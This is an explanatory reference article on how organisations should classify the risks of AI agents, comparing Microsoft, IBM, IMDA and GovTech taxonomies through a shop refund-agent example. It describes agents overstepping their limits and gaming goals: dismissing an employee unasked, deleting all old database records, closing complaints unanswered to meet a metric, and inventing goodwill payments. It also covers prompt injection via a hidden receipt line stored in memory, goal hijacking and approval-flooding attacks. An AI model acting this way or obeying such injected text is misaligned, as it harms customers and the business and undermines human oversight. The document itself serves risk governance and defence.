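# Sorting the risks of AI agents: familiar risks made larger, and risks that come from autonomous action

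## What changes when an AI system can act

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that can change things outside the system. Businesses increasingly build agents on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. While a chatbot only returns text, an agent can also update a customer's record, move money or send an email.

Organisations that use AI usually have a list of its risks, such as leaking personal data, treating some groups of people worse than others, giving attackers a way in, or reproducing copyrighted work. They have measures against each risk and someone responsible for them. Many of those measures were developed for systems that produced text for an employee, who then decided what to do with it. When the system acts by itself, some of these arrangements still work and others fail, and it is not always obvious which.

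The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an agent. A workable test, from OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, is whether the language model controls the sequence of steps. Simple chatbots don't meet this test, nor do programs that sort messages into angry and pleased. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, a legal commentary on a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the difference with everyday tasks. An assistant can draft an email that a person must then review and send, whereas an agent can accept and reschedule meetings while its user is offline.

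### One refund request, two systems

Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund a £60 pair of headphones 40 days after buying them. The shop normally accepts returns within 30 days, but it allows 60 days for December purchases. The customer bought the headphones in December, so the shop owes the refund.

The shop could give the customer's message and the returns policy to a language model, which drafts a reply for an employee. Or it could hand the whole request to an agent.

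| Step | With a drafting system | With an agent | What the employee could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the purchase | Employee opens the account | Agent queries the order database | Wrong customer; refund already paid |
| Apply the policy | Model suggests an answer, employee checks it | Agent reads the policy and decides | The December extension |
| Set the amount | Employee works it out | Agent works it out | A discount or delivery charge |
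| Pay | Employee enters the refund | Agent calls the payment function | An odd sum or an unfamiliar account |
| Reply | Employee edits and sends | Agent sends | A wrong promise; another customer's details |

At each of the five steps, the drafting system's output has no effect until an employee acts on it, while the agent's output takes effect without an employee's involvement. The shop probably never thought of most of these steps as safeguards. For example, an employee who opens the account as part of the job happens to see that the shop refunded this order last week. That check took no extra work and may not be on any list of precautions, so the shop can lose it without anyone deciding to give it up.

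If the model overlooks the December extension, the drafting system produces a wrong draft, which the employee may correct, but the agent sends a refusal and the customer loses £60. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, gives a similar example, in which an agent does not always take an extended returns policy into account.

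Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a day and the model misreads the policy in 2% of them, so either system produces 20 wrong answers. If employees catch 18 of the bad drafts, two reach customers. With the agent, all 20 do, so the harm is ten times as large even though the model is no worse. But if tired employees approve most drafts with little checking and catch only five of the bad ones, 15 wrong answers already reach customers, and the agent increases that number by only a third. The size of the change therefore depends on how well employees were catching errors, which few organisations are likely to have measured.

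The shop can restore human review at chosen points. OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds until confidence in the agent grows, and the CMA wants someone with appropriate experience to review the agent's exchanges with customers regularly. A periodic review happens after the agent has acted, so its value depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and easily the shop can undo what the agent did. If the agent wrongly refused a refund, the shop can apologize and pay it a week late, but it may not be able to recover money sent to a fraudster's account.

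### The parts of an agent

OpenAI lists three core parts of an agent: the model, its tools and its instructions. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework that IMDA adapted for its own diagram, lists tools, instructions and memory. IMDA's 2026 revision added controls and logging, bringing its list to eight parts. This longer list is better for managing risk because it includes the parts that restrain the agent and the parts that record what it did.

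In the refund agent, the *model* reads the customer's message and works out what to do. Its *instructions* are standing orders in ordinary language, such as to follow the returns policy and pass safety complaints to a person. *Memory* keeps information within one conversation or across many. In *planning*, the model produces a series of steps: look up the order, check the policy, pay the refund, reply. *Tools* are the functions that carry out those steps, such as an order search, a payment function and an email sender. *Protocols* are shared formats that connect an agent to tools and other agents; the Model Context Protocol is a common one for tools. *Controls* include limits on what the agent can see or change, automatic checks on its behaviour (guardrails), and requirements for human approval. *Logs* record its actions and decisions.

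Planning separates an agent from older automation. A conventional refund program follows steps its programmers wrote. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system whose language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running. Two runs on the same request can therefore take different paths. On Monday the refund agent might look for an earlier refund before paying, and on Tuesday it might skip the search, so a test that passed on Monday's path is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on Tuesday.

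The parts also matter more in combination than alone. Suppose a customer attaches a receipt with a hidden line exempting holders of a certain code from checks. This is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. A drafting system without memory would produce one bad draft, but an agent might pay the refund, store the false rule and apply it to the next customer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this pattern, in which an agent reads a poisoned attachment, acts on it and remembers it, as a persistent fault that no system without memory could create.

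The built-in controls on an agent depend on the software the shop uses to build it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the toolkit LangGraph can pause an agent before or after a step and replay a run, but the organisation must supply its own model of who has authority for what. The Claude Agent SDK includes a permission system, but the organisation must build its own record of where data came from. These products change every few months, but the shop will still have to build whatever controls its toolkit lacks.

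### Action space and autonomy

An agent's *action space* is the set of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. Its *autonomy* is the extent to which it decides how to reach a goal without a person's approval.

A refund agent that can only read orders has a smaller action space than one that can also pay refunds. Access to other companies' systems enlarges the space further. An agent that operates a computer through its screen and keyboard has a very large action space, since it can do whatever a person could do with that computer and a browser.

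*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's action space, which it calls "agency", and its autonomy as two things that can be adjusted separately to govern the agent. It gives the example of an agent that has only a calculator but runs large volumes of calculations in the background without supervision, so its action space is tiny and its autonomy is high. The reverse would be a refund agent that has access to orders, payments and email but must wait for an employee's approval before every step.

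An agent's autonomy is separate from its competence. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy to give an agent, and that they can design even a very capable one to consult its user before each action. They grade autonomy by the user's role, from least to most autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

The distinction helps an organisation rate a risk. IMDA lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as factors in how bad a failure would be, and autonomy as a factor in how likely one is. The split is useful only as a rough guide, because access to external systems belongs under both. It gives the agent more to damage and also exposes it to more hostile text. If the shop lowers the payment function's limit from £500 to £50, mistaken payments will be smaller but just as frequent. Adding an approval step would let fewer mistakes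 through without reducing their size.

Where a limit is enforced also matters. An instruction not to refund more than £200 works only as long as the model follows it, while a payment function that rejects larger sums works whatever the model decides. Keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try is one of ten design tenets that NIST published in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

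### What a risk register already holds

A *risk register* is an organisation's list of risks, each with its rating, controls and owner. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), guidance written for NIST, describes a typical one. Each row holds one scenario, with estimates of its likelihood and the damage it would do, which together are called "exposure". Other columns record the response to the risk, its cost, the owner and the current status.

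A *control* is a measure that makes a harm less likely, limits it or detects it. Quinn and colleagues warn against confusing security controls, which protect a system and its information, with internal controls, which give a board and its managers reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives. An agent can disrupt both. The password on the shop's payment system is a security control. A rule that a manager signs off every refund above £200 is an internal control, and it may well be listed in the finance department's register, where nobody connects it with AI.

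The *risk owner* is the person or team accountable for keeping a risk within agreed limits. The owner doesn't have to do the daily work. Quinn and colleagues allow for a separate risk manager who runs and monitors the response.

For the AI entries, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) has a profile for generative AI with standard wording for twelve risks. Four of them correspond to the usual worries:

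- Data privacy covers the leakage, unauthorised use or disclosure of personal and other sensitive data, and the identification of people in data that was supposed to be anonymous.
- Harmful bias covers systems that amplify existing prejudice, or that perform worse for some groups or languages.
- Information security covers AI that makes attacks easier to mount, along with the extra target that an AI system offers to attackers.
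- Intellectual property covers the reproduction of protected content without authorisation, and the exposure of trade secrets.

The shop's privacy row might describe a reply that contains another customer's address. The likelihood is rated low, the control is a filter for personal data, and the owner is the data protection manager. In Quinn and colleagues' approach, ratings in a register generally reflect current risk, meaning the risk after the measures management has already taken. Here the likelihood may be low mainly because an employee reads every reply before it is sent. Once an agent sends the replies without that check, the rating is out of date even though the row hasn't changed.

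### Which entries can stay as they are

The question is therefore which rows can keep their controls and owners when an agent takes over the work, and which need new ones. NIST faces a similar question in its incident-response guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The reason for a split is that a technically secure system can still do harm. If the shop's own agent used valid credentials to pay the wrong people, security staff looking for an intruder would find none.

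Three US agencies, including NIST, call some of these cases "control incidents". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker caused through prompt injection, so the poisoned receipt would not qualify by itself.

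Treating a familiar risk as new causes problems, and so does treating a new risk as familiar. If the shop treats data leaks by its agent as an entirely new risk, it may set up a second privacy review with a second owner. Two teams then test the same filter, or each assumes that the other has tested it.

The opposite mistake leaves a risk uncontrolled. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, alongside a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a threshold. The first agent could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks. If the shop files this under "inaccurate answers", it will check the support agent's accuracy. That check may find nothing wrong, since each agent is doing the job it was built for. The CMA holds a business responsible for an AI agent's actions just as it does for an employee's, even if another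 company designed the agent, and a breach of consumer protection law can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

An uncontrolled risk may go unnoticed until it causes an incident, whereas duplicated work shows up in a budget. This is a reason to give a doubtful entry at least a provisional owner. The case for adding approval steps everywhere is weaker, because the same reviewers would have to handle them all. IMDA warns that people who must oversee agents continuously start to trust them too readily and tire of their alerts.

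An *amplified risk* is a harm that AI systems could already cause when they only produced outputs for people to use, and that becomes more likely or more severe when they can act. An *agency risk* is a harm that arises only if the system can choose and carry out actions. Published frameworks disagree over whether agents bring any new risks.

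## Where published frameworks draw the line

Microsoft, IBM and two Singapore government bodies, IMDA and GovTech, have each published a list of what can go wrong with AI agents. The lists overlap considerably but differ on which risks they call new. Microsoft treats biased decisions about who gets what as a novel problem, IBM treats them as an old problem that agents make worse, and IMDA treats them as familiar. GovTech, the government's technology agency, sorts risks by the part of the agent they come from and doesn't label them new or old. Much of the disagreement comes from what each organisation compares agents with, and the rest from whether it is labelling a harm or the way the harm happens.

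### Microsoft's "novel" and "existing" failures

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a classification of the ways agents can fail. The team drew on its own attacks on Microsoft's agents, on reviews by other groups in the company and on interviews with outside developers.

Microsoft defines a novel failure as one that is unique to agentic AI and that nobody has observed in non-agentic generative AI. An example is a breakdown in the messages between two agents. An existing failure is one that people have observed in other AI systems but that becomes more likely or more damaging in an agent. Examples include bias and hallucination (presenting something false as fact).

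Microsoft also separates security from safety. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, such as when an attacker changes the agent's goal. A safety failure harms users or society, such as when a system gives some users worse service without being told to.

The two distinctions make a grid with four cells. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, places 27 failures in the grid, 10 of them novel and 17 existing.

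| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4: harmful content in messages between agents; unfair allocation among users; loss of an organisation's own knowledge; putting the goal ahead of people's safety | 6: an attacker takes over an agent, adds one, impersonates one, redirects the flow of work, tampers with the way new agents are set up, or spreads a rule-breaking prompt across several agents |
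| Existing | 7: too little transparency and accountability; unhealthy attachment to an agent; bias amplification; posing as a human; consent requests that users can't understand; hallucination; misread instructions | 10: poisoned or stolen memory; poisoned knowledge base; prompt injection from outside material; bypassed human approval; compromised tools; incorrect permissions; exhausted resources; poor isolation; excessive agency; losing track of where data came from |

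"Existing" here roughly means an amplified risk. Bryan and colleagues left out any older failure that agents don't change, so an organisation already has more to manage than the 17 they list. Copyright infringement is missing, for instance, although the language model inside an agent can still copy protected work.

Bryan and colleagues expect all six novel security failures mainly in systems with several agents, and another novel failure, harmful content passing between agents, requires at least two. That leaves three novel failures for a shop with a single refund agent. The agent might favour some customers when it has to balance their needs. It might pursue its goal at the expense of people or other systems. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that has to keep adding records to a nearly full database makes room by deleting all the old ones. Or the shop might hand over a task so completely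 that, if the supplier goes out of business, no employee knows how to do it.

Several of the existing failures can occur only in a system that can act. To illustrate excessive agency, Bryan and colleagues describe a manager who asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent has access to every function of the personnel system, and it dismisses the employee without consulting anyone. This appears to be an agency risk, since a system that only gives advice can't dismiss anybody.

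The team was probably comparing agents with the AI products already in use in early 2025, some of which had memory, tools or approval prompts. The paper's reasoning on poisoned memory supports this, since it notes that a few AI systems already had a memory to poison. A company whose only previous AI was a drafting system without memory would have no earlier experience of that failure, however the paper classifies it.

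The definition of "novel" also contains two tests that can give different results, whether a failure is unique to agents and whether anyone has observed it elsewhere. The first depends on what is possible, and the second on what people have reported so far. If a researcher finds the failure in an ordinary chatbot next month, it will no longer pass the second test, even though the shop's agent and its controls haven't changed.

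### What Microsoft added in 2026

The classification did change a year later, in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons:

- Open-source agent software spread faster than security teams had prepared for. An audit of OpenClaw, an agent platform that appeared in January 2026, found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after its launch.
- The Model Context Protocol became the usual way to connect models to tools, and software built around it accumulated 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 2025.
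- Agents that operate a computer through its screen moved from research into everyday products.
- The red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents. The 2025 list was largely a forecast, and the attacks confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others.

The update added seven categories:

- *Supply chain compromise*: an attacker plants instructions in a plugin, prompt template or tool that the agent takes from outside.
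- *Goal hijacking*: instructions that look like part of the task quietly change what the agent is working towards.
- *Trust escalation between agents*: a compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and the coordinating agent doesn't check.
- *Visual attacks*: an attacker hides instructions in an image, in tiny text or in a part of the screen that a person wouldn't see.
- *Session contamination*: material that enters early in a long session biases the later steps, though no single step looks wrong.
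- *Protocol and plugin abuse*: a malicious server overrides the behaviour of a trusted one, for example.
- *Capability disclosure*: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask for approval.

Not all of the seven risks added to the list are new, so it would be wrong to combine them with the original ten and report 17 novel risks. The announcement uses the word "novel" only for supply chain compromise. Goal hijacking is now a separate entry, but the 2025 list partly covered it under the takeover of an agent. Microsoft compares trust escalation to the "confused deputy", an old software flaw in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Capability disclosure already happens in chatbots, where leaked instructions mostly embarrass the company. It is an amplified risk in agents because an attacker can learn from the same leak which tools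 to target.

Even the classification of supply chain compromise as novel is debatable. Microsoft calls it novel because attackers had no such opening until agents began reading tool descriptions from third-party registries. But the 2025 list classed prompt injection from outside documents as existing, and the mechanism is the same, with the hostile text in a tool description instead of a document. If a new location for that text is enough to make a failure novel, the novel list will grow every time a product gains a new source to read.

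Giving the new location its own entry is still useful in practice, because a filter that checks customers' attachments won't check tool descriptions. The update therefore recommends treating these descriptions as code and keeping the agent on a fixed version of them. The shop needs these extra measures whether or not it considers the risk new.

### IBM's labels and the generation before

IBM has twice labelled AI risks by how new they are, each time against a different baseline. In February 2025, IBM's *AI risk atlas* (2025), an online catalogue, used three tags. "Traditional" risks apply to older models as well as to generative AI. "Amplified" risks may also apply to older models, but generative AI makes them worse. The third tag, shown on entries as "specific", marks new risks that come with generative AI. The atlas tagged data poisoning as traditional, exposing personal information as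 amplified, and hallucination and prompt injection as specific.

A month later the company's AI Ethics Board moved the comparison forward by a generation. IBM's *AI agents* (2025) measures agents against foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Like Bryan's team, the board included only what agents add or worsen. It lists 13 risks, of which five are new and eight amplified. The new ones are:

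- bias that an agent introduces when it modifies a dataset
- redundant actions, including endless loops
- attacks on the outside resources an agent relies on
- mistakes in the function calls that operate its tools
- sharing confidential information with tools or other agents

The atlas then gained agent-specific entries with their own tags. One from May, IBM's *AI agents' impact on human agency risk for AI* (2025), covers people losing the habit of thinking and choosing for themselves and is tagged "Amplified by agentic AI". The February atlas already had an entry on the impact on human agency, tagged as amplified by generative AI. Both entries cover the same concern, and neither tag indicates how much AI amplifies it.

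IBM uses "new" to mean new since the previous generation of AI. This is reasonable for a company that updated its risk register for generative AI and now wants to know what to add for agents. It is less helpful for a company that skipped that update, because prompt injection is already part of the baseline and so would not be labeled as new.

The Ethics Board's paper usefully gives a reason for every label. It attributes the increase in discriminatory actions to the agent's autonomy, because the agent can take actions that affect the world, consult biased resources and choose between resources in a biased way. A risk manager can check whether each of these applies to a particular agent. If the agent cannot choose between resources, the last one does not apply.

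The stated reason for a label doesn't always explain it, though. IBM classes sharing confidential information with a user as an amplified risk and sharing it with a tool as a new one, but explains both by saying that an agent has many components and can act. The two entries differ in who receives the data. A chatbot could already reveal a secret to its user, but only a system that calls tools can pass it to a tool.

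IBM's later publications don't keep to this division consistently. The e-book *AI for business* merges the two data-leak entries into one and calls it new. *Getting your organization ready to scale responsible agentic AI* discusses only the leak to users and calls it amplified.

### IMDA on familiar risks and new sources

"The risks themselves are familiar," IMDA writes in version 1.5 of its framework, which it published in May 2026 and updated in June. Agents are software built on language models, so they inherit the weaknesses of both. They can have ordinary software flaws such as SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into an input field, as well as the hallucination, bias, data leakage and prompt injection that affect language models.

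On this view, only the components through which these problems can surface are new. A hallucination in the planning component produces a plan that can't achieve the task. In the tools component, it produces a call to the wrong function or to one that doesn't exist. A badly chosen protocol server might contain code that steals the user's data.

Yet IMDA also refers repeatedly to "new risks" in the same framework. In the executive summary, it says that agents' greater capabilities bring these risks and that organisations should adapt their structures and processes to account for them. It opens the chapter on risk assessment by saying that the new risks come especially from agents' access to sensitive data and their ability to change their environment.

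The two statements are compatible if "risk" means a type of failure in the first and a new way for that failure to do damage in the second. Old harms would then have new causes. IMDA probably means this, though its framework doesn't say so explicitly.

The claim that these risks are familiar is easier to defend for some harms than for others. IMDA lists five types: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. It describes bias and data breaches as known problems of language models, but gives no such precedent for the other three. When an agent deletes a company's live code, for example, the failure looks more like that of a faulty script than of a faulty chatbot. It is familiar only if agents are compared with all software, and by that standard very little could count as new.

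IMDA is least certain about systems of several agents. It says researchers are still studying how far these systems bring risks of a different kind. One candidate is collusion, in which pricing agents at different companies watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to. Even this has a precedent, since economists have studied it in simpler pricing algorithms.

IMDA describes the risks of agents as familiar, but it still asks for technical controls on planning, tools and protocols, and says that organisations will need new ways of testing agents. Even if IMDA is right about the harms, that doesn't settle which existing controls to keep, because a familiar harm can still require a new control.

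### GovTech's alternative to sorting by novelty

GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability framework sorts risks by where in the system they originate, which avoids the argument over which risks are familiar and which come from autonomous action. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* sets out three origins. Components are the parts of a single agent, such as its model or its memory. Design covers how agents connect to each other, what roles and access they have, and how the organisation monitors them. Capabilities are what the system can do by itself, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments.

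The framework uses capabilities rather than individual tools as its unit of analysis, because several search tools do much the same thing, while one connection to a code repository can allow many different actions. A rule for every tool would be too detailed and would soon be out of date.

Each entry in the register must combine an origin, a type of failure, and a resulting hazard. The failure may come from the agent, an attacker who manipulates it, or a tool that malfunctions. For example, when a malicious website injects instructions, the origin is the capability to search the internet, the failure is outside manipulation, and the hazard could be almost any safety or security harm.

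The organisation then scores each entry from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and drops those below its chosen threshold. GovTech works through two imaginary systems. A research assistant that only plans, converses and searches the web has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the threshold and call for 17 controls. A coding assistant that can also run code, change files and manage systems has 48, of which 25 pass. Part of the difference comes from the coding assistant's lower likelihood threshold (three rather than four), so the figures don't measure how much riskier the second system is.

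This method ties the refund agent's register to what the agent can do. Paying refunds is a business transaction, so the register lists unauthorised payments and leaked payment credentials as risks. If the shop removed the payment function, it would delete both entries. A label such as "novel" or "amplified" can't be used this way, because it describes agents in general and doesn't change when the shop changes its own agent.

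The method has drawbacks, however. The draft register lists copyright infringement and the disclosure of personal information alongside unauthorised payments, without showing which of them an organisation already manages. A shop that adopted the whole register could easily duplicate its existing privacy entry. Prompt injection also appears under both internet search and computer use, although GovTech acknowledges that some of the controls overlap.

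The paper suggests limiting the register to risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps out speculation, but it also keeps out a real risk until somebody has documented it. The paper also says that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

### Five risks in four lists

The table shows where each organisation puts five risks that a business is likely to care about. If a list has no entry by a risk's name, the table gives the closest match.

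| Risk | Bryan and colleagues, Microsoft | IBM | IMDA | GovTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased allocation | Novel | Amplified, as discriminatory actions | Familiar | A hazard: biased decisions |
| Leaked confidential data | Existing, through incorrect permissions or lost records of origin | Amplified if a user receives it, new if a tool does | Familiar, with wider access to data | Memory, content generation and computer use |
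| Prompt injection | Existing | Amplified, as exploited trust mismatch | Familiar | Internet search and computer use |
| Bypassed human approval | Existing | No separate entry | One form of unauthorised action | Closest match: payments outside approval limits |
| Excessive permissions | Existing | A cause of data leaks | Part of the agent's action space | Design: roles and access |

The frameworks disagree about when biased allocation became a risk. Bryan and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages calendars for staff around the world and, having no rules about priority, favours those in the United States. Chatbots don't allocate meeting times, so the risk is new if agents are compared with chatbots. But older AI systems have long decided who gets a loan or an interview. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on IBM's catalogue, therefore labels unfair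 decisions by a model as traditional.

Microsoft's definitions don't settle whether biased allocation is an "existing" or a "novel" risk, because it partly fits both. People have seen it in other AI systems, which makes it existing, but not in generative systems that only produce text, which suggests it is novel. IBM's Ethics Board and IMDA avoid this problem by looking at the harm, which is unfair treatment of a group whatever the technology. Microsoft's "novel" label would mislead a bank that already tests its lending models for fairness, but it is a reasonable warning for a shop that has only used a chatbot.

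The organisations classify different stages of the same data leak. IMDA starts from the harm and adds that an agent can wrongly change data as well as reveal it. Bryan and colleagues start from the cause. In one of their examples, an agent has access to personnel files that its users are not allowed to read, and a user gets the raw data with a carefully worded request. In another, a document loses its "classified" marking as agents pass it along. IBM sorts leaks by recipient. This is useful to a shop whose privacy filter checks only its replies to customers, because the filter would miss data sent to a tool.

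The four frameworks come closest to agreement on prompt injection, since none treats the basic attack as starting with agents. But IBM lists related attacks under both headings. Its amplified risks include injection attacks that cross a trust boundary and lead to unintended tool use. Its new risks include attacks on outside resources that trick the agent into pursuing a different goal or downloading malware. A web page with hidden instructions could fit either category, because the first is based on the method of attack and the second on what the attacker tampered with.

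Bypassed approval differs because it is a failed control, and the harm depends on which action gets through. Bryan and colleagues classify it as an existing risk because current systems already ask for approval. They expect it to do more damage as those requests become rarer and protect more valuable actions. In their example, an attacker floods a user with requests until the user, worn down, approves the one the attacker wants.

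IMDA's version includes an agent that fails to ask for approval when company policy says it should, even with no attacker involved. A shop that copied only Microsoft's entry would prepare for a flood of approval requests but might never test whether the agent asks when it should. In the attacks behind the 2026 update, Microsoft exploited bypassed approval more consistently than any other failure, so the label "existing" doesn't mean the risk is less urgent.

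When a risk first appeared matters least for excessive permissions. Companies gave employees and programs too much access long before they had AI. Bryan and colleagues classify the problem as an existing one for agents too, but warn that agents will need broader access than earlier systems. Too much access does no damage by itself, but it makes unauthorised payments, leaks and deletions possible. A register that lists it beside them therefore counts a cause and its effects as separate risks. GovTech puts excessive permissions under roles and access, which is the most practical of the four placements because it points to the person who can reduce the agent's permissions.

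## How to decide which kind a risk is

The published lists disagree mainly because they compare agents with different things. A company can avoid this by comparing its agent with the same agent minus one power, the power to act without approval. The comparison shows where a risk comes from, but not whether the company's existing control will still work. Sorting a risk therefore takes two questions:

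- *The cause question*: if the agent kept its model, data and users but could no longer act without approval, how much of the harm would remain?
- *The control question*: what does the existing control assume, and does the agent break that assumption?

Both questions, the table that combines them and the arithmetic are this reference's own synthesis and have not been tested on a real organisation's risk register. The accounts of agency behind the cause question and some of the reasoning about which assumptions fail come from published research.

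### How much of the harm would remain

To answer the cause question, imagine that the agent runs as it does now, except that an employee sees every action before it takes effect and can refuse it. If the harm would be just as large, it is a familiar risk. If it would be smaller, it is an amplified risk, and if it would disappear, it is an agency risk. The refund agent can produce all three:

- *Copied text.* The agent's replies sometimes reproduce a paragraph from a rival's product guide. An employee is unlikely to recognise the paragraph, so the harm stays about the same. This is a familiar risk.
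- *Misread policy.* Attentive employees would stop 18 of the agent's 20 wrong answers a day but miss the other two, so this is an amplified risk.
- *Closed complaints.* The shop tells the agent to keep the number of open complaints low, and the agent closes some without answering them. An employee who had to approve each closure would refuse, so this is an agency risk.

The shop should imagine an employee like the staff it has, with the time they actually get. If the imagined employee were a perfect reviewer who stopped every harm, every risk would look like an agency risk, and if the employee approved everything, every risk would look familiar.

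It can then write the answer as a share:

share due to autonomy = (harm with the agent − harm with approval) ÷ harm with the agent

A share near 0% means a familiar risk, a share near 100% means an agency risk, and a share in between means an amplified risk. In the misread policy example, attentive employees let 2 of 20 wrong answers through, so the share is (20 − 2) ÷ 20, or 90%. If tired employees let 15 through, the share falls to 25%. The risk is amplified in both cases.

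The closest published precedent is from Feng and colleagues, who take one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, and describe how it would handle the same research request at each of their five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user plans the work, and the agent may suggest a search but doesn't run it until the user agrees. At the middle level, the agent plans the research itself and the user sends comments. They don't use the comparison to sort risks, but it suggests that a shop could try the comparison in practice as well as imagine it, by requiring employees to approve the agent's actions for two weeks and counting what they refuse and what they miss.

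### What an approval step leaves in place

Approval removes only part of what makes a system agentic. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent products, describes agentic systems by four properties taken from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*:

- *Underspecification*: the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
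- *Directness of impact*: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- *Goal-directedness*: it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Each property is a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues give the example of doing a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, chooses the papers and writes the notes. With a more agentic system, the person supplies only a topic, and may not be able to specify which papers count as relevant.

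In this account, autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues describe them as autonomous but lacking agency.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, divides "agenticness" into the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability to unexpected events, and independent execution. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. An adviser that recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes trades worth millions.

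| Account | Removed by approval | Left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Directness of impact | Underspecification, goal-directedness, long-term planning |
| Shavit and colleagues | Most of independent execution | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Most of autonomy, part of efficacy | Goal complexity, generality |

The properties in the last column can cause harm even when a person approves every step. Suppose the agent finds that customers end a chat sooner if it adds £2 of goodwill to their refund. Shop policy allows up to £5, so an employee reviewing these payments would approve nearly every one. At 1,000 refunds a day, they would cost the shop about £730,000 a year.

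Applying the cause question would misclassify this risk as familiar. The agent devised and used the tactic of paying customers to leave, which nobody at the shop had decided to do. An agency risk requires a system that both chooses actions and carries them out, and approval restricts only its ability to carry them out.

If a harm still happens with approval in place, the shop should also imagine that employees choose the steps and the model only answers their questions. The goodwill payments would then stop, so they are an agency risk that approval doesn't catch. The copied paragraph would still appear in the model's answers, so it remains a familiar risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, makes a similar separation. It lists specification gaming, where a system meets its stated objective in an unintended way, under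 agency, and warns against confusing agency with autonomy.

The answers can change when the agent changes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that tools, memory or better reasoning can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same, and they see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment. A shop that gives its agent a new tool should therefore ask the cause question again.

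Their numerical scores are harder to reuse. They rate an agent's environment as simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the agent's effects pass through a person. A refund agent changes real bank balances directly but touches nothing physical, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

### What the existing control assumes

To answer the control question, the risk owner can complete the sentence "This control works because...". Four endings cover many of the controls a company is likely to have around its AI.

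| Assumption | A control that relies on it | How the agent breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the output first | An employee checks replies for other customers' details | The agent sends the reply itself |
| Access rights belong to a person | Each employee can open accounts only in their own region | The agent uses one login for every region, whoever is asking |
| The steps are fixed | A test follows the standard refund process | The agent changes the order or skips a step |
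| Each decision can be reviewed | A supervisor checks 20 refunds a week | The harm comes from a pattern across thousands of refunds |

The assumption that work follows fixed steps is the easiest to overlook, because it is rarely written into the control. In *Agentic AI Governance*, Stevens-Hall argues that permissions, approval workflows and defined roles all depend on specifying acceptable behaviour in advance, while agents work out their own steps. This is convincing for workflows but too broad for permissions, since a limit built into the payment function holds whatever steps the agent takes.

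Review has two weaknesses. First, examining one decision probably won't explain a series of long-term decisions, as Chan and colleagues warn. A supervisor who looks at a single £2 payment, for example, has nothing to object to. Second, a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true, according to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. A reviewer is better off checking the log of what the agent did. Even then, Reed and colleagues argue that oversight is meaningful only if reviewers have the visibility, expertise, authority and practical capacity to act.

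Reed and colleagues found that regulation also expects the people carrying out an activity to know its risks and be able to control them. They examined UK rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services, together with the EU's AI Act. If an AI system only presents information, a person still decides, and the firm must make sure staff don't simply approve whatever the system suggests. If the system acts by itself, people know less about the risks and have less control over them.

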